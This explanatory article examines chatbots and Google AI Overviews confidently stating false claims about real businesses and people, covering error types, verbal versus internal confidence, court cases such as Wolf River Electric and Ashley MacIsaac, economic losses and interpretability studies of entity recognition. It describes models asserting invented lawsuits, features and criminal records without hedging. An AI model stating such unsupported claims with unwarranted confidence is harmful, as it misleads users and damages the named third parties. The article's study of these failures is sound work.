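# Confident False Claims by Chatbots About Real Products, Businesses and People

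## What counts as a false claim about a third party?

Chatbots and AI search summaries sometimes give false answers to questions about real companies, products and people. Suppose a homeowner asks a chatbot whether a roofing firm with six employees is trustworthy. The chatbot says that the firm opened in 2009, holds a state licence, and settled a lawsuit with customers in 2022 over unfinished work. The first two claims are true, but there was no lawsuit. The homeowner hires another roofer, and the firm never learns why.

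The roofing firm is a third party, which means a company, product maker or person that an answer describes but that is neither the user nor the provider. The provider is the company that offers the chatbot or search summary to the public. In one real case, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, falsely stated that a German association received government funding, according to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026). In another, a court in Aachen issued an interim order against false claims about a senior hospital doctor in Google's AI Mode, a conversational form of its search, according to Schebitz's *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (2026). A Munich court issued a similar interim order for two publishers, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*. A Minnesota solar company has also sued Google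 over an alleged error of this kind.

### How an answer comes about

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it assigns sensible probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage. To answer a question, the model selects a token, adds it to the text and predicts again. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, treats false output as a natural result of this design, because the same statistical prediction that produces accurate sentences can also produce inaccurate ones.

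A chatbot is a product that lets people converse with a language model. An AI search summary is text that a model writes in response to an ordinary search. Google's version, the AI Overview, appears above the list of links, and people who read it may never have chosen to consult a chatbot. In July 2026, anyone who searched Google for Anna Mae's Bakery could see a summary with the false claim that the shop was closing on July 31 (MediaPost, *Bakery Owner Panicked After AI Overview Hung A Closing Sign*, 2026).

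Chatbots answer some questions using only the question itself and what they retained from training, which includes nothing about events after the training text ends. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues describe asking three popular models in May 2025 for the title of lead author Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None of the models searched the web, and each gave a different title. One model attributed the dissertation to Harvard in 2005, another to MIT in 2007, and the third dated it 2002. All three titles sounded like the work of a computer scientist, but every title and year was wrong.

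Other answers use retrieval, in which software searches for documents and gives them to the model before it writes. AI search summaries depend on retrieval, and many chatbots use it for questions about current facts. The model can then draw on more than what it learned in training, but a retrieved page may be old, mistaken or about somebody else, and the model can misread a page that is correct.

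### False compared with what?

These errors are usually called hallucinations, which *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines as content that is fluent and grammatical but "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence". NIST prefers "confabulation" and notes some commenters' objection that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to a machine. Alansari and Luqman point out that early language models often produced nonsense when they went wrong, so their errors were easy to spot. A modern chatbot's errors are harder to notice because it can describe an invented lawsuit as fluently as a real one.

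The definition, though, covers both false statements and statements that merely lack support. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces this split to the history of the term "hallucination". Machine translation researchers first used it for translations unrelated to the source text. Summarization researchers used it for anything the source document did not support, even if it was true. Later work applied it to statements that conflict with facts about the world. Suppose a model receives a passage that gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and then answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher would mark that answer as a hallucination, but a researcher who studies general question answering would mark it correct.

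Under the proposed remedy, the evaluator first specifies three things: the reference that determines what is true, the part of it the model had access to, and a rule for resolving conflicts between sources. The evaluator then breaks the answer into separate claims and labels each one true, false or unknown. An answer with at least one false claim counts as a hallucination.

A claim about a third party is false if it doesn't match the real world at the time of the answer, so a test of faithfulness to sources can give the wrong result. The test will pass a search summary that repeats a web page's error about the roofing firm, even though the summary makes a false claim about the firm. It will also fail a summary that gives the firm's correct opening year if no retrieved page contains that year. True claims in the same answer don't offset a false one. Two-thirds of the roofing answer was accurate,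 which may well have made the false claim about a lawsuit easier to believe.

The "unknown" label also matters more here than for famous subjects. Liu and colleagues want evaluators to use it whenever they cannot check a claim, rather than automatically counting the claim as a hallucination. Evaluators will often be unable to check claims about a six-person firm, because the firm may be the only party that knows, for example, whether it offers a ten-year guarantee. A bare opinion ("a bit overpriced") may have no truth value to check.

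### The kinds of error

Errors about third parties take several forms. The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Invented feature or price | An answer quotes a $9 monthly plan that a software company has never sold. |
| Invented wrongdoing | An answer describes an accountant's fraud settlement, although nobody has ever accused the accountant of fraud. |
| Conflation | An answer gives a dentist in Leeds the disciplinary record of a dentist in Bristol with the same name. |
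| Outdated fact | An answer lists a hotel's pool as closed two years after it reopened. |
| Denial that a new product exists | An answer dismisses a camera as a rumour a month after it went on sale. |
| Wrong contact details | An answer gives a stranger's mobile number as a clinic's booking line. |
| Words falsely attributed to a named source | An answer quotes a harsh restaurant review that the named newspaper never ran. |

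Conflation, in which facts about one company or person are attached to another, is the hardest of these to catch by ordinary fact-checking because every component can be accurate while the answer as a whole is false. This is the central point of *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026). Somebody who checks the dentist example piece by piece will find a real dentist in Leeds and a real disciplinary case, since the only error is the link between them.

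False attribution can harm two parties at once, such as the restaurant and the newspaper in the example above. It can also happen when the model has been given the correct text. Liu and colleagues construct a case in which a news article reports that a company missed its revenue forecast and that its chief executive, Jane Smith, blamed supply problems. The model's summary gives the correct revenue figure but reports that the company beat the forecast and that Smith praised its strong performance.

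A false claim can harm a business without accusing it of anything. Semrush, a marketing-software vendor, reports in its blog article *How Feature Upvote fixed Google’s wrong AI Overview answer* that Google's AI Overview was wrong about whether Feature Upvote, a software product, has an API (an interface that lets other programs connect to it). A buyer who needs an API and reads that there is none will probably look elsewhere. But lacking an API is not disgraceful, so a law that protects reputation may be a poor fit for such a claim.

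It is often impossible to tell from a chatbot's answer what kind of error it contains. A false closing date for a bakery might be invented, or it might come from an old notice or another bakery with a similar name. The difference matters because an up-to-date page from the owner could plausibly correct an outdated fact, but may do little if the model has confused the bakery with another business.

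### Confident wording and internal confidence

"Confident" can describe the wording of an answer, which the user sees, or the computation behind it. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) compares three ways a model's output can convey doubt: a hedge such as "might", a low score on a numerical scale, and abstention, which means declining to assert something, for example by saying "I don't know". A flat statement contains none of these. The model's internal confidence concerns the probabilities it assigned while producing the text, which most users never see.

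A chatbot can sound confident when its answer is wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. None of the replies included a hedge, so an ordinary user, who asks only once, would not discover that the model had no stable answer.

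Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, put numbers on this gap. They studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. For each step they scored the decisiveness of the wording, $D$, from 0 to 1, and estimated the internal confidence, $C$, on the same scale. The match between them is

$$F = 1 - |D - C|.$$

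One way to estimate $C$ is to restart the model ten times from the same point and count how many of the new continuations agree with the original. If the sentence "The firm settled a lawsuit in 2022" has a decisiveness of 1 and only three of the ten continuations agree with it, $C$ and $F$ are both 0.3, which means decisiveness and $C$ match poorly. The other two estimates use the probabilities of individual tokens and the model's internal numerical states.

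Across seven models and five sets of problems in mathematics, science, law and general reasoning, the models' wording was an unreliable guide to their internal confidence. Prompts that had helped ordinary models express doubt mostly failed with reasoning models. The three estimates of $C$ also differed substantially for the same text, so "internal confidence" is not a single quantity that a provider could simply measure and display.

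A claim can be false even when its wording perfectly matches the model's internal confidence. The model must also be calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. On one set of expert questions in the study by Gani and colleagues, an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was right only 6.3 percent of the time. The average decisiveness of its reasoning was 0.68, and the three estimates of its internal confidence averaged between 0.65 and 0.73. Its wording and internal state were about equally overconfident on average, so more candid wording would not have helped much. The study's models were small or older open ones tested on exam problems, so the figures do not carry over to questions about roofing firms, but the distinction between candid wording and calibration still applies.

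*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a different failure in small models, those with three to nine billion parameters. When asked to state their confidence as a percentage, these models give a near-maximum figure more than 90 percent of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The spread of their internal token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones considerably better, but users don't see this warning signal.

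A false claim is confident if its wording expresses no doubt, whatever probability the model assigned to it. Wording matters here because it causes the harm to the third party. NIST describes the risk as users believing false content, often because of its confident tone, and then acting on it or passing it along.

### When a company's own chatbot gets the company wrong

Two well-known decisions concern a different situation, where a chatbot on a company's own website misstates that company's terms or its staff's qualifications.

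*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned an airline chatbot that told a passenger he could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy ruled out claims after travel. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. It held Air Canada responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

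In the German case, the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Aesthetify, a cosmetic-treatment company whose chatbot had described its two managing doctors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. They held no such qualification, and the company's website had never claimed they did. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm treated the answers as Aesthetify's own commercial conduct. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), and the ruling was not final as of June 2026.

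The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sees the two rulings as an emerging sign that judges will apply the same liability standards to chatbot statements as to static content. That is a reasonable reading for companies that deploy chatbots, but much of the reasoning depends on facts that are missing when the false claim is about a third party. The Canadian tribunal derived Air Canada's duty of care from its commercial relationship with the passenger, and the roofing firm has no such relationship with the chatbot's provider. The Hamm court relied on Aesthetify's control over its chatbot, which the company had demonstrated after the complaint by adding an instruction and a keyword filter that stopped the false answers. The roofing firm cannot add either safeguard to the provider's chatbot. The German court's reasoning about consumers applies more easily to third parties. The judges rejected the argument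 that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and will check, and found that many place particular trust in a computer's answer.

In both cases the company had chosen the tool, and the customer was misled. When a chatbot misdescribes a third party, the user is still misled, but much of the loss can fall on a person or business that neither chose the tool nor took part in the conversation. That third party may also never see the evidence. The Air Canada passenger had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and a reason to use it. The homeowner who read about the lawsuit may have a screenshot too, but believes the answer and so has no reason to send it to the roofing firm.

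## What do these errors cost the businesses and people described?

Four cases show most fully what a false answer can cost a third party. In two, a solar installer and a musician say they lost work after AI search summaries falsely accused them of wrongdoing. In the other two, ChatGPT sent people to software companies for features the companies did not have. The evidence comes mostly from lawsuits and the companies' own blogs. As of the latest reports, no court had determined the amount of anyone's loss.

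### Lost sales

Wolf River Electric sells and installs solar panels in Minnesota. On September 2, 2024, its employees found a Google AI Overview stating that the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit ever existed, according to *Wolf River Google AI Lawsuit* (2025), the complaint the company filed against Google in state court in March 2025.

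The AI Overview cited four web pages. Two are about a lawsuit that the attorney general filed in 2022 against other solar companies and lenders, and Wolf River alleges that neither page mentions Wolf River. The other two are a newspaper article about hidden fees in solar sales and a customer review. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, a trade-press account, reports that none of the cited sources mentioned the firm, but the complaint alleges this only about the two pages on the 2022 lawsuit. The AI Overview seems to have confused Wolf River with the companies that the attorney general sued.

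Other searches produced different summaries. One dated the lawsuit to March 2024. The attorney general did sue four solar lenders that month, but Wolf River does not lend money. Another implied that the firm had contributed to settlements worth more than $300,000. Google's autocomplete suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to people typing the firm's name. Some summaries advised readers to contact the attorney general's office, and Wolf River alleges that several customers did. A note that "Generative AI is experimental" appeared only after a reader clicked "Show more".

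The complaint itemises four lost deals, all from March 2025.

| Date | What the firm lost | Reason the customer gave | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 3 | Contract for 32 panels | Lawsuits that appeared on googling the firm | $39,680 |
| March 4 | Unsigned proposal | Online research showing a lawsuit by the attorney general | $26,400 |
| March 5 | Contract for 104 panels | Google's statements about a lawsuit | $150,000 |
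| March 11 | A non-profit's solar and lighting projects | "Several lawsuits in the last year" | $174,044 |

These alleged losses add up to about $390,000. The allegations are unusually specific, with contract numbers for most of the deals. One customer sent a salesperson a screenshot of the false summary. The customer with the $150,000 contract left even after Wolf River's chief executive explained that the claims were false, which suggests that a firm's denial may not undo much of the damage.

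Some of the other losses are harder to tie to Google. The March 4 customer mentioned online research in general, and by then a Reddit user had repeated the false claim in a discussion of the firm. Wolf River also says that competitors were using the claim against it, so a customer could have heard it from any of these sources. The AI Overview might still have been where the claim started, but Wolf River would need to trace each path to prove it. The figures in the table are prices, and the firm loses less than the price on a cancelled contract because it no longer has to buy the panels or pay a crew to install them.

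Wolf River's damages claims go far beyond these deals. The complaint seeks more than $50,000 on each of three defamation counts. A letter served with it put the firm's 2024 losses at $24.7 million, and in June 2025 the firm estimated its damages at roughly $110 million to $210 million. Both figures appear in the court order quoted in *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Neither the complaint nor the quoted passages explain how the firm calculated them.

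The itemised deals all fell through in 2025, so none of them can be part of the $24.7 million figure for 2024. PPC Land describes that figure as lost sales, which would mean about 250 customers of the average size in the table. Wolf River may have lost that many, since PPC Land calls it Minnesota's largest solar contractor and reports that its salespeople noticed cancellations late in 2024. But unless the summaries had been appearing well before employees found them in September, the firm would have had to lose most of those customers in four months. Until Wolf River explains its method, the itemised deals are much better evidence than the totals.

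So far the courts have decided only which court should hear the case, not whether Google defamed anyone. Google moved it to federal court in June 2025. On January 9, 2026, Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to Minnesota state court because Google had missed a 30-day deadline that began when it received the $24.7 million letter. The Volokh Conspiracy calls the case considerably stronger than earlier cases of its kind, because Wolf River appears to have evidence of real economic loss and appears not to be a public figure, which would lower the degree of fault it must prove.

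Google responded publicly that "with any new technology, mistakes can happen" and that it had "acted quickly to fix it", which comes close to admitting the error but not the losses. According to PPC Land, a search for "wolf river electric complaint" on November 11, 2025 still returned the claim that the attorney general was suing the firm.

### A cancelled concert

The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac lost a booking because of a false AI Overview. He was due to play for the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax, on December 19, 2025. The First Nation confronted him with a summary that falsely described him as a sex offender, then cancelled the concert. It later apologised publicly, explaining that it had acted on "incorrect information generated through an AI-assisted search" (quoted in Stoddard, 2026, *Ashley MacIsaac Files Lawsuit Against Google For AI Overview Inaccuracy*).

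This is better evidence of cause than anything in the Wolf River complaint, because it comes from the party that made the decision and had nothing to gain by admitting it. The size of the loss is much less clear. MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario in February 2026 for $1.5 million, with $500,000 each in general, aggravated and punitive damages. General damages compensate for harm such as injury to reputation, aggravated damages compensate for conduct that made the injury worse, and punitive damages punish the defendant. None of these sums is an estimate of lost concert fees.

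According to the lawsuit, the summary stated that courts had convicted MacIsaac of sexual assault, internet luring involving a child and assault causing bodily harm, and that he was on the national sex offender registry. MacIsaac has said the information came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. In May 2026, the radio station CKOM reported his account of a performance a few days after he learned of the summary, when he was afraid for his safety on stage because of what it had labelled him.

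No court tested these claims. MacIsaac filed a notice ending the lawsuit on July 29, 2026, according to *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Powless, 2026). The cancellation is confirmed, but no court decided whether Google was responsible or put a value on the harm.

Accusations like these can hurt a business even when they are vaguer than a claim that someone has a criminal record. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google's summaries falsely linked the two Munich publishers to scams. A customer who reads the word "scam" has little reason to look further.

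### Customers who come for something that does not exist

A false claim can also bring in customers. Soundslice makes software that turns photographs of sheet music into notation that musicians can play back and edit. Its founder, Adrian Holovaty, regularly reads the error logs to see which images the scanner handles badly. In 2025 he began to find screenshots of ChatGPT conversations in the logs. The screenshots contained ASCII tablature, guitar music written in ordinary typed characters, which Soundslice had never supported.

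In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* (2025), Holovaty recalls being puzzled for weeks until he tried ChatGPT himself and found it was telling people to create a Soundslice account and import their tablature to hear it played. New users were arriving with a false idea of the product, only to find that it had no such feature. Holovaty considered putting disclaimers all over the site but decided to build the feature, which had been near the bottom of the list of software he expected to write that year.

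The error took up development time that Soundslice would have spent on something else, and it may have lost the company goodwill among users who came before the feature existed. Holovaty gives no figure for either. The company also gained, since ChatGPT was sending it a steady stream of new users and some presumably stayed. He describes his feelings as conflicted because he was glad to add a useful tool but felt that the company's hand "was forced in a weird way".

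In early 2023, ChatGPT was recommending OpenCage, a company whose software converts place names into map coordinates and back, for finding a mobile phone's location from its number alone. It also supplied computer code for doing this. OpenCage had never offered such a service and says it is technically unable to. People signed up for a free trial, made a few requests and gave up. The company was soon answering support requests about it every day.

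ChatGPT probably did not invent this claim. Nearly a year earlier, in April 2022, OpenCage (2022) warned about YouTube tutorials that made it too. The method they taught identified the country from the phone number's dialling code and sent the country's name to OpenCage, which returned a point in the middle of that country. Anyone who looked up an Indian number got coordinates in central India, wherever the phone was. OpenCage believes that ChatGPT learned the claim from these tutorials, which is plausible, although the company could not inspect the training data.

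OpenCage's comparison gives a rough idea of how much a chatbot can add to an existing error. According to the company, the videos had brought in a handful of frustrated users, and ChatGPT made the problem "several orders of magnitude bigger". Taken literally, that would mean thousands of people, but OpenCage published no counts and was plainly exasperated, so the phrase is best read as "far more". The company responded by writing a blog post it could direct the confused newcomers to.

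Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and no outsider has audited them. But neither company was seeking damages, and the events they describe are mundane and fairly easy to believe. Neither account includes figures for the hours or money lost.

### Why the loss falls on an outsider

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on somebody outside the transaction that produces it. When the homeowner in the earlier example asks a chatbot about the roofing firm, the transaction is between the homeowner and the chatbot's provider. The homeowner gets a quick answer, often for free, and the provider gets a subscriber or attention it can sell to advertisers. If the answer contains an invented lawsuit, the roofing firm loses the job, and neither the homeowner nor the provider has to take that loss into account.

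Providers have some reason to care about accuracy, because people stop using a product when they catch it making mistakes. But the homeowner who believes the invented lawsuit hasn't caught a mistake, and may think the chatbot prevented an expensive one. Competition for users therefore pushes providers to fix the errors that users can detect, and a false claim about an obscure firm is among the hardest to detect.

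The roofing firm may not know what a chatbot has said about it, because it cannot see other people's conversations. Search summaries are easier to check, since the owner can type in the firm's name. But Wolf River's complaint reproduces different text for each of several similar searches, so an owner who tries only one or two phrases may miss the damaging summary. Even after finding it, the firm cannot easily prove who read it, because any records of who received a particular AI answer belong to the provider.

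All four deals in Wolf River's complaint involved people who were already dealing with the firm and so had an occasion to explain why they were leaving. Wolf River quite possibly lost more business from people who read the claim and never contacted the firm, but it would struggle to show it.

The third party's loss can be larger than the loss to society as a whole. If the homeowner hires another roofer, that roofer gains most of what the first one lost. Society loses the difference in price or quality of work between the roofer the homeowner would have chosen and the one who got the job, plus the time everybody spends sorting out the confusion. Adding up lost contracts will therefore overstate the total economic damage. OpenCage's support work is different, because no competitor gained from the hours the company spent explaining that it could not locate phones.

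One could reasonably object that third parties aren't only victims, since chatbots also recommend businesses, and a firm pays nothing for an accurate answer that brings in a customer. Even Soundslice's false referrals had some value. Businesses as a group may gain more from chatbot answers than they lose, but the gains and losses fall on different firms. A roofer whom a chatbot falsely describes as having been sued gets no benefit from free referrals to a roofer across town.

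### A worked example

Some invented numbers illustrate how large an unnoticed loss can be. Suppose the roofing firm normally receives 400 enquiries a year, and a false claim about a lawsuit circulates for a full year.

| Quantity | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Enquiries in a normal year | 400 |
| Share of these potential customers who see the false claim | 10% |
| Share of those who then don't call | 40% |
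| Share of enquiries that become jobs | 25% |
| Margin on a job, after materials and labour | $3,000 |
| Cost of checking AI answers for an hour a week | $2,600 a year |

The annual loss in dollars is

$$L = 400 \times 0.10 \times 0.40 \times 0.25 \times 3000 = 12{,}000.$$

The false claim reaches 40 people and puts off 16 of them, four of whom would have hired the firm. Losing $12,000 is noticeable for a business with six employees, but the owner would probably not notice what caused the loss. If customers call independently of one another and calls average 400 a year, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{400} = 20$, so a fall of 16 is within the ordinary variation from year to year. The weather and the housing market add further variation.

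The owner could look for errors instead of waiting for them to show up in the accounts. Suppose an hour of checking each week would catch the false claim early enough to save half the loss, or $6,000. The checking costs $2,600 a year whether or not there is an error, so it pays for itself only if the annual chance of such an error is above 43 percent. If the chance is 5 percent, the expected saving is $300, and the owner is right not to check.

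Among 1,000 similar firms with the same 5 percent chance of a loss, about 50 would lose $12,000 each, or $600,000 in total. If all 1,000 paid for weekly checks, they would spend $2.6 million to save $300,000. Having each firm do its own monitoring is a very expensive way to find errors, which matters in deciding who should bear the cost.

The result depends heavily on how many potential customers see the false claim. If it appears in an AI Overview whenever somebody searches for the firm's name, half of them might see it. The loss would then rise to $60,000, and checking would pay once the chance of an error exceeded about 9 percent. Larger profit margins also increase the loss and lower that threshold. A solar company selling six-figure systems therefore has good reason to monitor Google's summaries for errors about its business, but a window cleaner probably doesn't.

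### The cases nobody noticed

Each case above came to light through fairly lucky circumstances. Holovaty reads his error logs, and users happened to upload screenshots that showed their ChatGPT conversations. OpenCage asks new users how they heard of it, and it contacted those who had stopped using the service. The First Nation showed MacIsaac the summary when it could have cancelled without giving a reason. Wolf River had customers who explained their decisions and an in-house lawyer who could sue.

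Some errors are also much easier to notice than others. Businesses find out about an invented feature when people complain that it doesn't work, but people who are told about an invented fault, or told that a real feature doesn't exist, stay away. Published stories therefore probably overrepresent invented features and spectacular accusations, and miss many dull errors, such as a wrong price or a missing service, that send customers elsewhere.

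This bias makes errors look rarer and more costly on average than they are. Suppose chatbots make 1,000 false claims about businesses, of which 900 cost the victims $500 each and 100 cost $20,000 each. If victims discover 1 percent of the $500 errors and 30 percent of the $20,000 errors, they will find 39 errors with an average cost of $15,500. The true average is $2,450, so treating the known cases as typical would overstate it by a factor of about six. The known losses would add up to about $600,000, a quarter of the true total of $2.45 million.

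Nobody knows how often such errors are discovered, so the published cases cannot be corrected for this bias. They show that false answers can lose a musician a concert and cause a company weeks of confusion, and Wolf River's itemised contracts are decent evidence of lost sales. But the cases cannot be used to estimate how many other firms are losing business in the same way. That would require a sample of businesses chosen regardless of whether anybody had complained.

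## Why do models state false things about real names from memory?

Without retrieval, a chatbot can use only the prompt and what the model retained from training. That includes a lot about famous companies but very little about a six-person roofing firm.

### From a name to a false sentence

The model splits a name in a prompt into tokens and passes them through a series of layers. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues traced this process in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). Early layers combine the parts of the name at its last token. In later layers, components called attention heads copy facts associated with the name to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token.

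If a model has learned facts about a name, such as Michael Jordan's link to basketball, it can use them to continue a prompt. Without such facts, the rest of the prompt still makes some words far more probable than others. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, without the usual chat format. Haiku wrote "Pickleball" and then correctly described it as a paddle sport. In ordinary text, the name of a sport nearly always follows "plays the sport of", so "pickleball" is a sensible continuation even though it is only a guess about Batkin.

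Models invent some kinds of fact more often than others. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models 3,000 questions about made-up companies, products, people and other things, so the right response was always to decline. For each of 15 kinds of fact, they also measured how well a single formula could convert a model's internal representation of the subject into its representation of the answer. Models invented answers more often for the kinds of fact where the formula worked better, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. The formula works well for a product's maker and less well for a company's chief executive.

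The formula may lead a model to the right category of answer even when the model has no particular answer. When the researchers asked about the iISO flash shoe, a real camera fitting, a model named Nike as its developer. But the finding is a correlation, and the instruction to answer in "a single short phrase" may have discouraged the models from declining to answer.

### A floor under the error rate

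Kalai and colleagues proved that some of these errors follow from the goal of training, even if every sentence in the training text is true. The proof applies to base models, which have learned to predict text but have not had the further training that turns them into chatbots.

Kalai and colleagues showed that a base model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate on a sorting task. The task mixes true statements with an equal number of random false ones, and a statement is classed as true if the model assigns it more than a certain probability. Models sort spellings well because spelling has patterns, but no pattern connects a firm's name to the day of the year on which it registered. If the training text never mentioned that day, the model cannot distinguish the true date from the 364 false ones.

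The next step is to estimate how often questions will concern facts that the training text left out. The proof uses a method from Alan Turing based on the facts that appear exactly once. If these make up a large share of a sample, the sample probably missed many others. The model may well have memorised the facts it saw once, but their share estimates the chance that the next question is about a fact it never saw.

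With probability of at least 99 percent, the share of false answers satisfies

$$\text{err} \geq s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $s$ is the share of them whose fact appears only once, and $E$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration at one probability threshold, and ordinary training tends to keep it small. The theorem assumes that each question has a single correct answer, that this answer can be written in only one way, and that it is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions. It also assumes that the training examples contain no errors and that questions come up as often in use as in training.

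Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of small firms' registration days, and 200 of them are the only mention of that firm's date. Then $s$ is 0.2, and for very large samples the lower bound on a base model's error rate on such questions approaches 20 percent. At $N = 1{,}000$, the third term is about 2.4, so the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. The table keeps the 20 percent share, with $E = 364$ and $\delta = 0$.

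| Training examples | Facts seen once | Third term | Guaranteed minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 2.42 | None |
| 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 0.118 | 7.7% |
| 100,000,000 | 20,000,000 | 0.015 | 18.0% |

$N$ counts statements, not distinct facts. If the text covers 1,000 firms, with 200 founding dates appearing once and the other 800 appearing ten times each, $N$ is 8,200 and $s$ is only 2.4 percent. $s$ is this low because the theorem weights questions by how often they appear in training, so most of them would be about the better-documented firms. A chatbot whose users ask mainly about obscure firms would presumably do worse.

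The bound is also uninformative for yes-or-no questions, such as whether anybody has sued the roofing firm, because there is only one wrong answer and the second term alone is therefore 2. Kalai and colleagues have a separate theorem for questions with few options, but it doesn't depend on how many facts appeared once. The argument therefore explains invented dates, names and prices better than invented accusations.

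A finished chatbot can still avoid false answers. For example, a program that looks up answers in a fixed, correct list and otherwise replies "I don't know" never makes a false claim. The bound allows this because the program is badly calibrated as a predictor of text, which makes $\delta$ large. Developers can move a model in that direction after the first stage of training, although common tests that reward guessing push the other way. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, recounts a broader theorem that every computable model must hallucinate. The theorem's proof constructs a set of correct answers specifically to contradict the model, so it doesn't show how often a chatbot will be wrong about actual firms.

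### Why small businesses are so exposed

Most small businesses rarely appear in training text, and models do worse on subjects that rarely appear there. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested this with Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, ranked by how many people read their Wikipedia pages. Bielik-11B, a Polish language model, answered correctly 6 percent of the time for the least-read tenth and 68 percent for the most-read tenth. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites earlier research that found models are more likely to fabricate information about concepts that are rarer in training text.

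Even the least-read tenth of people in Brzezinka's study had Wikipedia pages, but few small firms do. Varga (2026), in *Per-Entity Bias Mapping for AI Visibility*, checked 50 little-known Hungarian companies and found that only 12 percent had an entry in Wikipedia or its sister database Wikidata. A typical small firm would therefore probably rank below everyone in Brzezinka's study.

Some facts about a firm also appear online more often than others. Dozens of directories may list the roofing firm's address, while the terms of its guarantee appear on one page or nowhere. A model could then get the address right and make up the terms of the guarantee in the same answer.

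### How a model recognises a name

Chatbots decline some questions about obscure names. When the researchers asked Haiku about Michael Batkin in the normal chat format, it apologised and named no sport. To respond differently to Batkin and Jordan, the model needs some internal signal that separates names it has facts about from names it doesn't.

Ferrando and colleagues looked for this signal in Gemma, using the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler components, they found one component that was active mainly on known names and another mainly on unknown ones. Both did so in all four categories. The misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the "unknown" component.

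They then changed the strength of these signals while the two-billion-parameter chat model answered 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" signal made the model decline almost every question, and removing that signal from its weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" signal reduced refusals only slightly, but in one case the model invented an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent basketball player it had previously declined to discuss. The signals also controlled how strongly the attention heads drew on the name. Effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

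Lindsey and colleagues found a related arrangement among the components they identified in Haiku, which they call features. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default in any chat. Features that respond to familiar names suppress this group, which lets the model answer. The researchers tested this explanation by changing the strength of the features.

| Question | Change to the model | Result |
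|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Strengthened "known answer" features | Named a seemingly random sport |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Weakened "known answer" features | Sometimes gave a word suggesting uncertainty |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Strengthened "unknown name" features | Did not decline |

The last result does not fit the simple account, and the changes generally had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Their methods gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are ones where the methods worked.

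Brzezinka's experiments on a newer model, Gemma-4-12B, support the general idea. Brzezinka adjusted a familiarity signal in the model while asking it about athletes. Lowering the signal raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24 percent to 100 percent. Raising it cut refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73 percent to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of people who did not exist. Random changes of the same size mostly produced garbled text. The experiment shows that the signal can control refusals, but it doesn't prove that it normally does, because Brzezinka applied the change throughout the answer.

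A model can also distinguish real from invented names internally and still never decline to answer. Bielik-11B and two other models did this across 1,600 answers. Gemma refused 52 to 64 percent of the time for real people, depending on their occupation, but only 3 percent of the time for cities. Its caution seems to depend on the type of subject as well as on familiarity. The test did not include businesses, so it is unclear whether Gemma would treat a roofing firm more like a person or a city.

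### When the name is familiar but the fact is not

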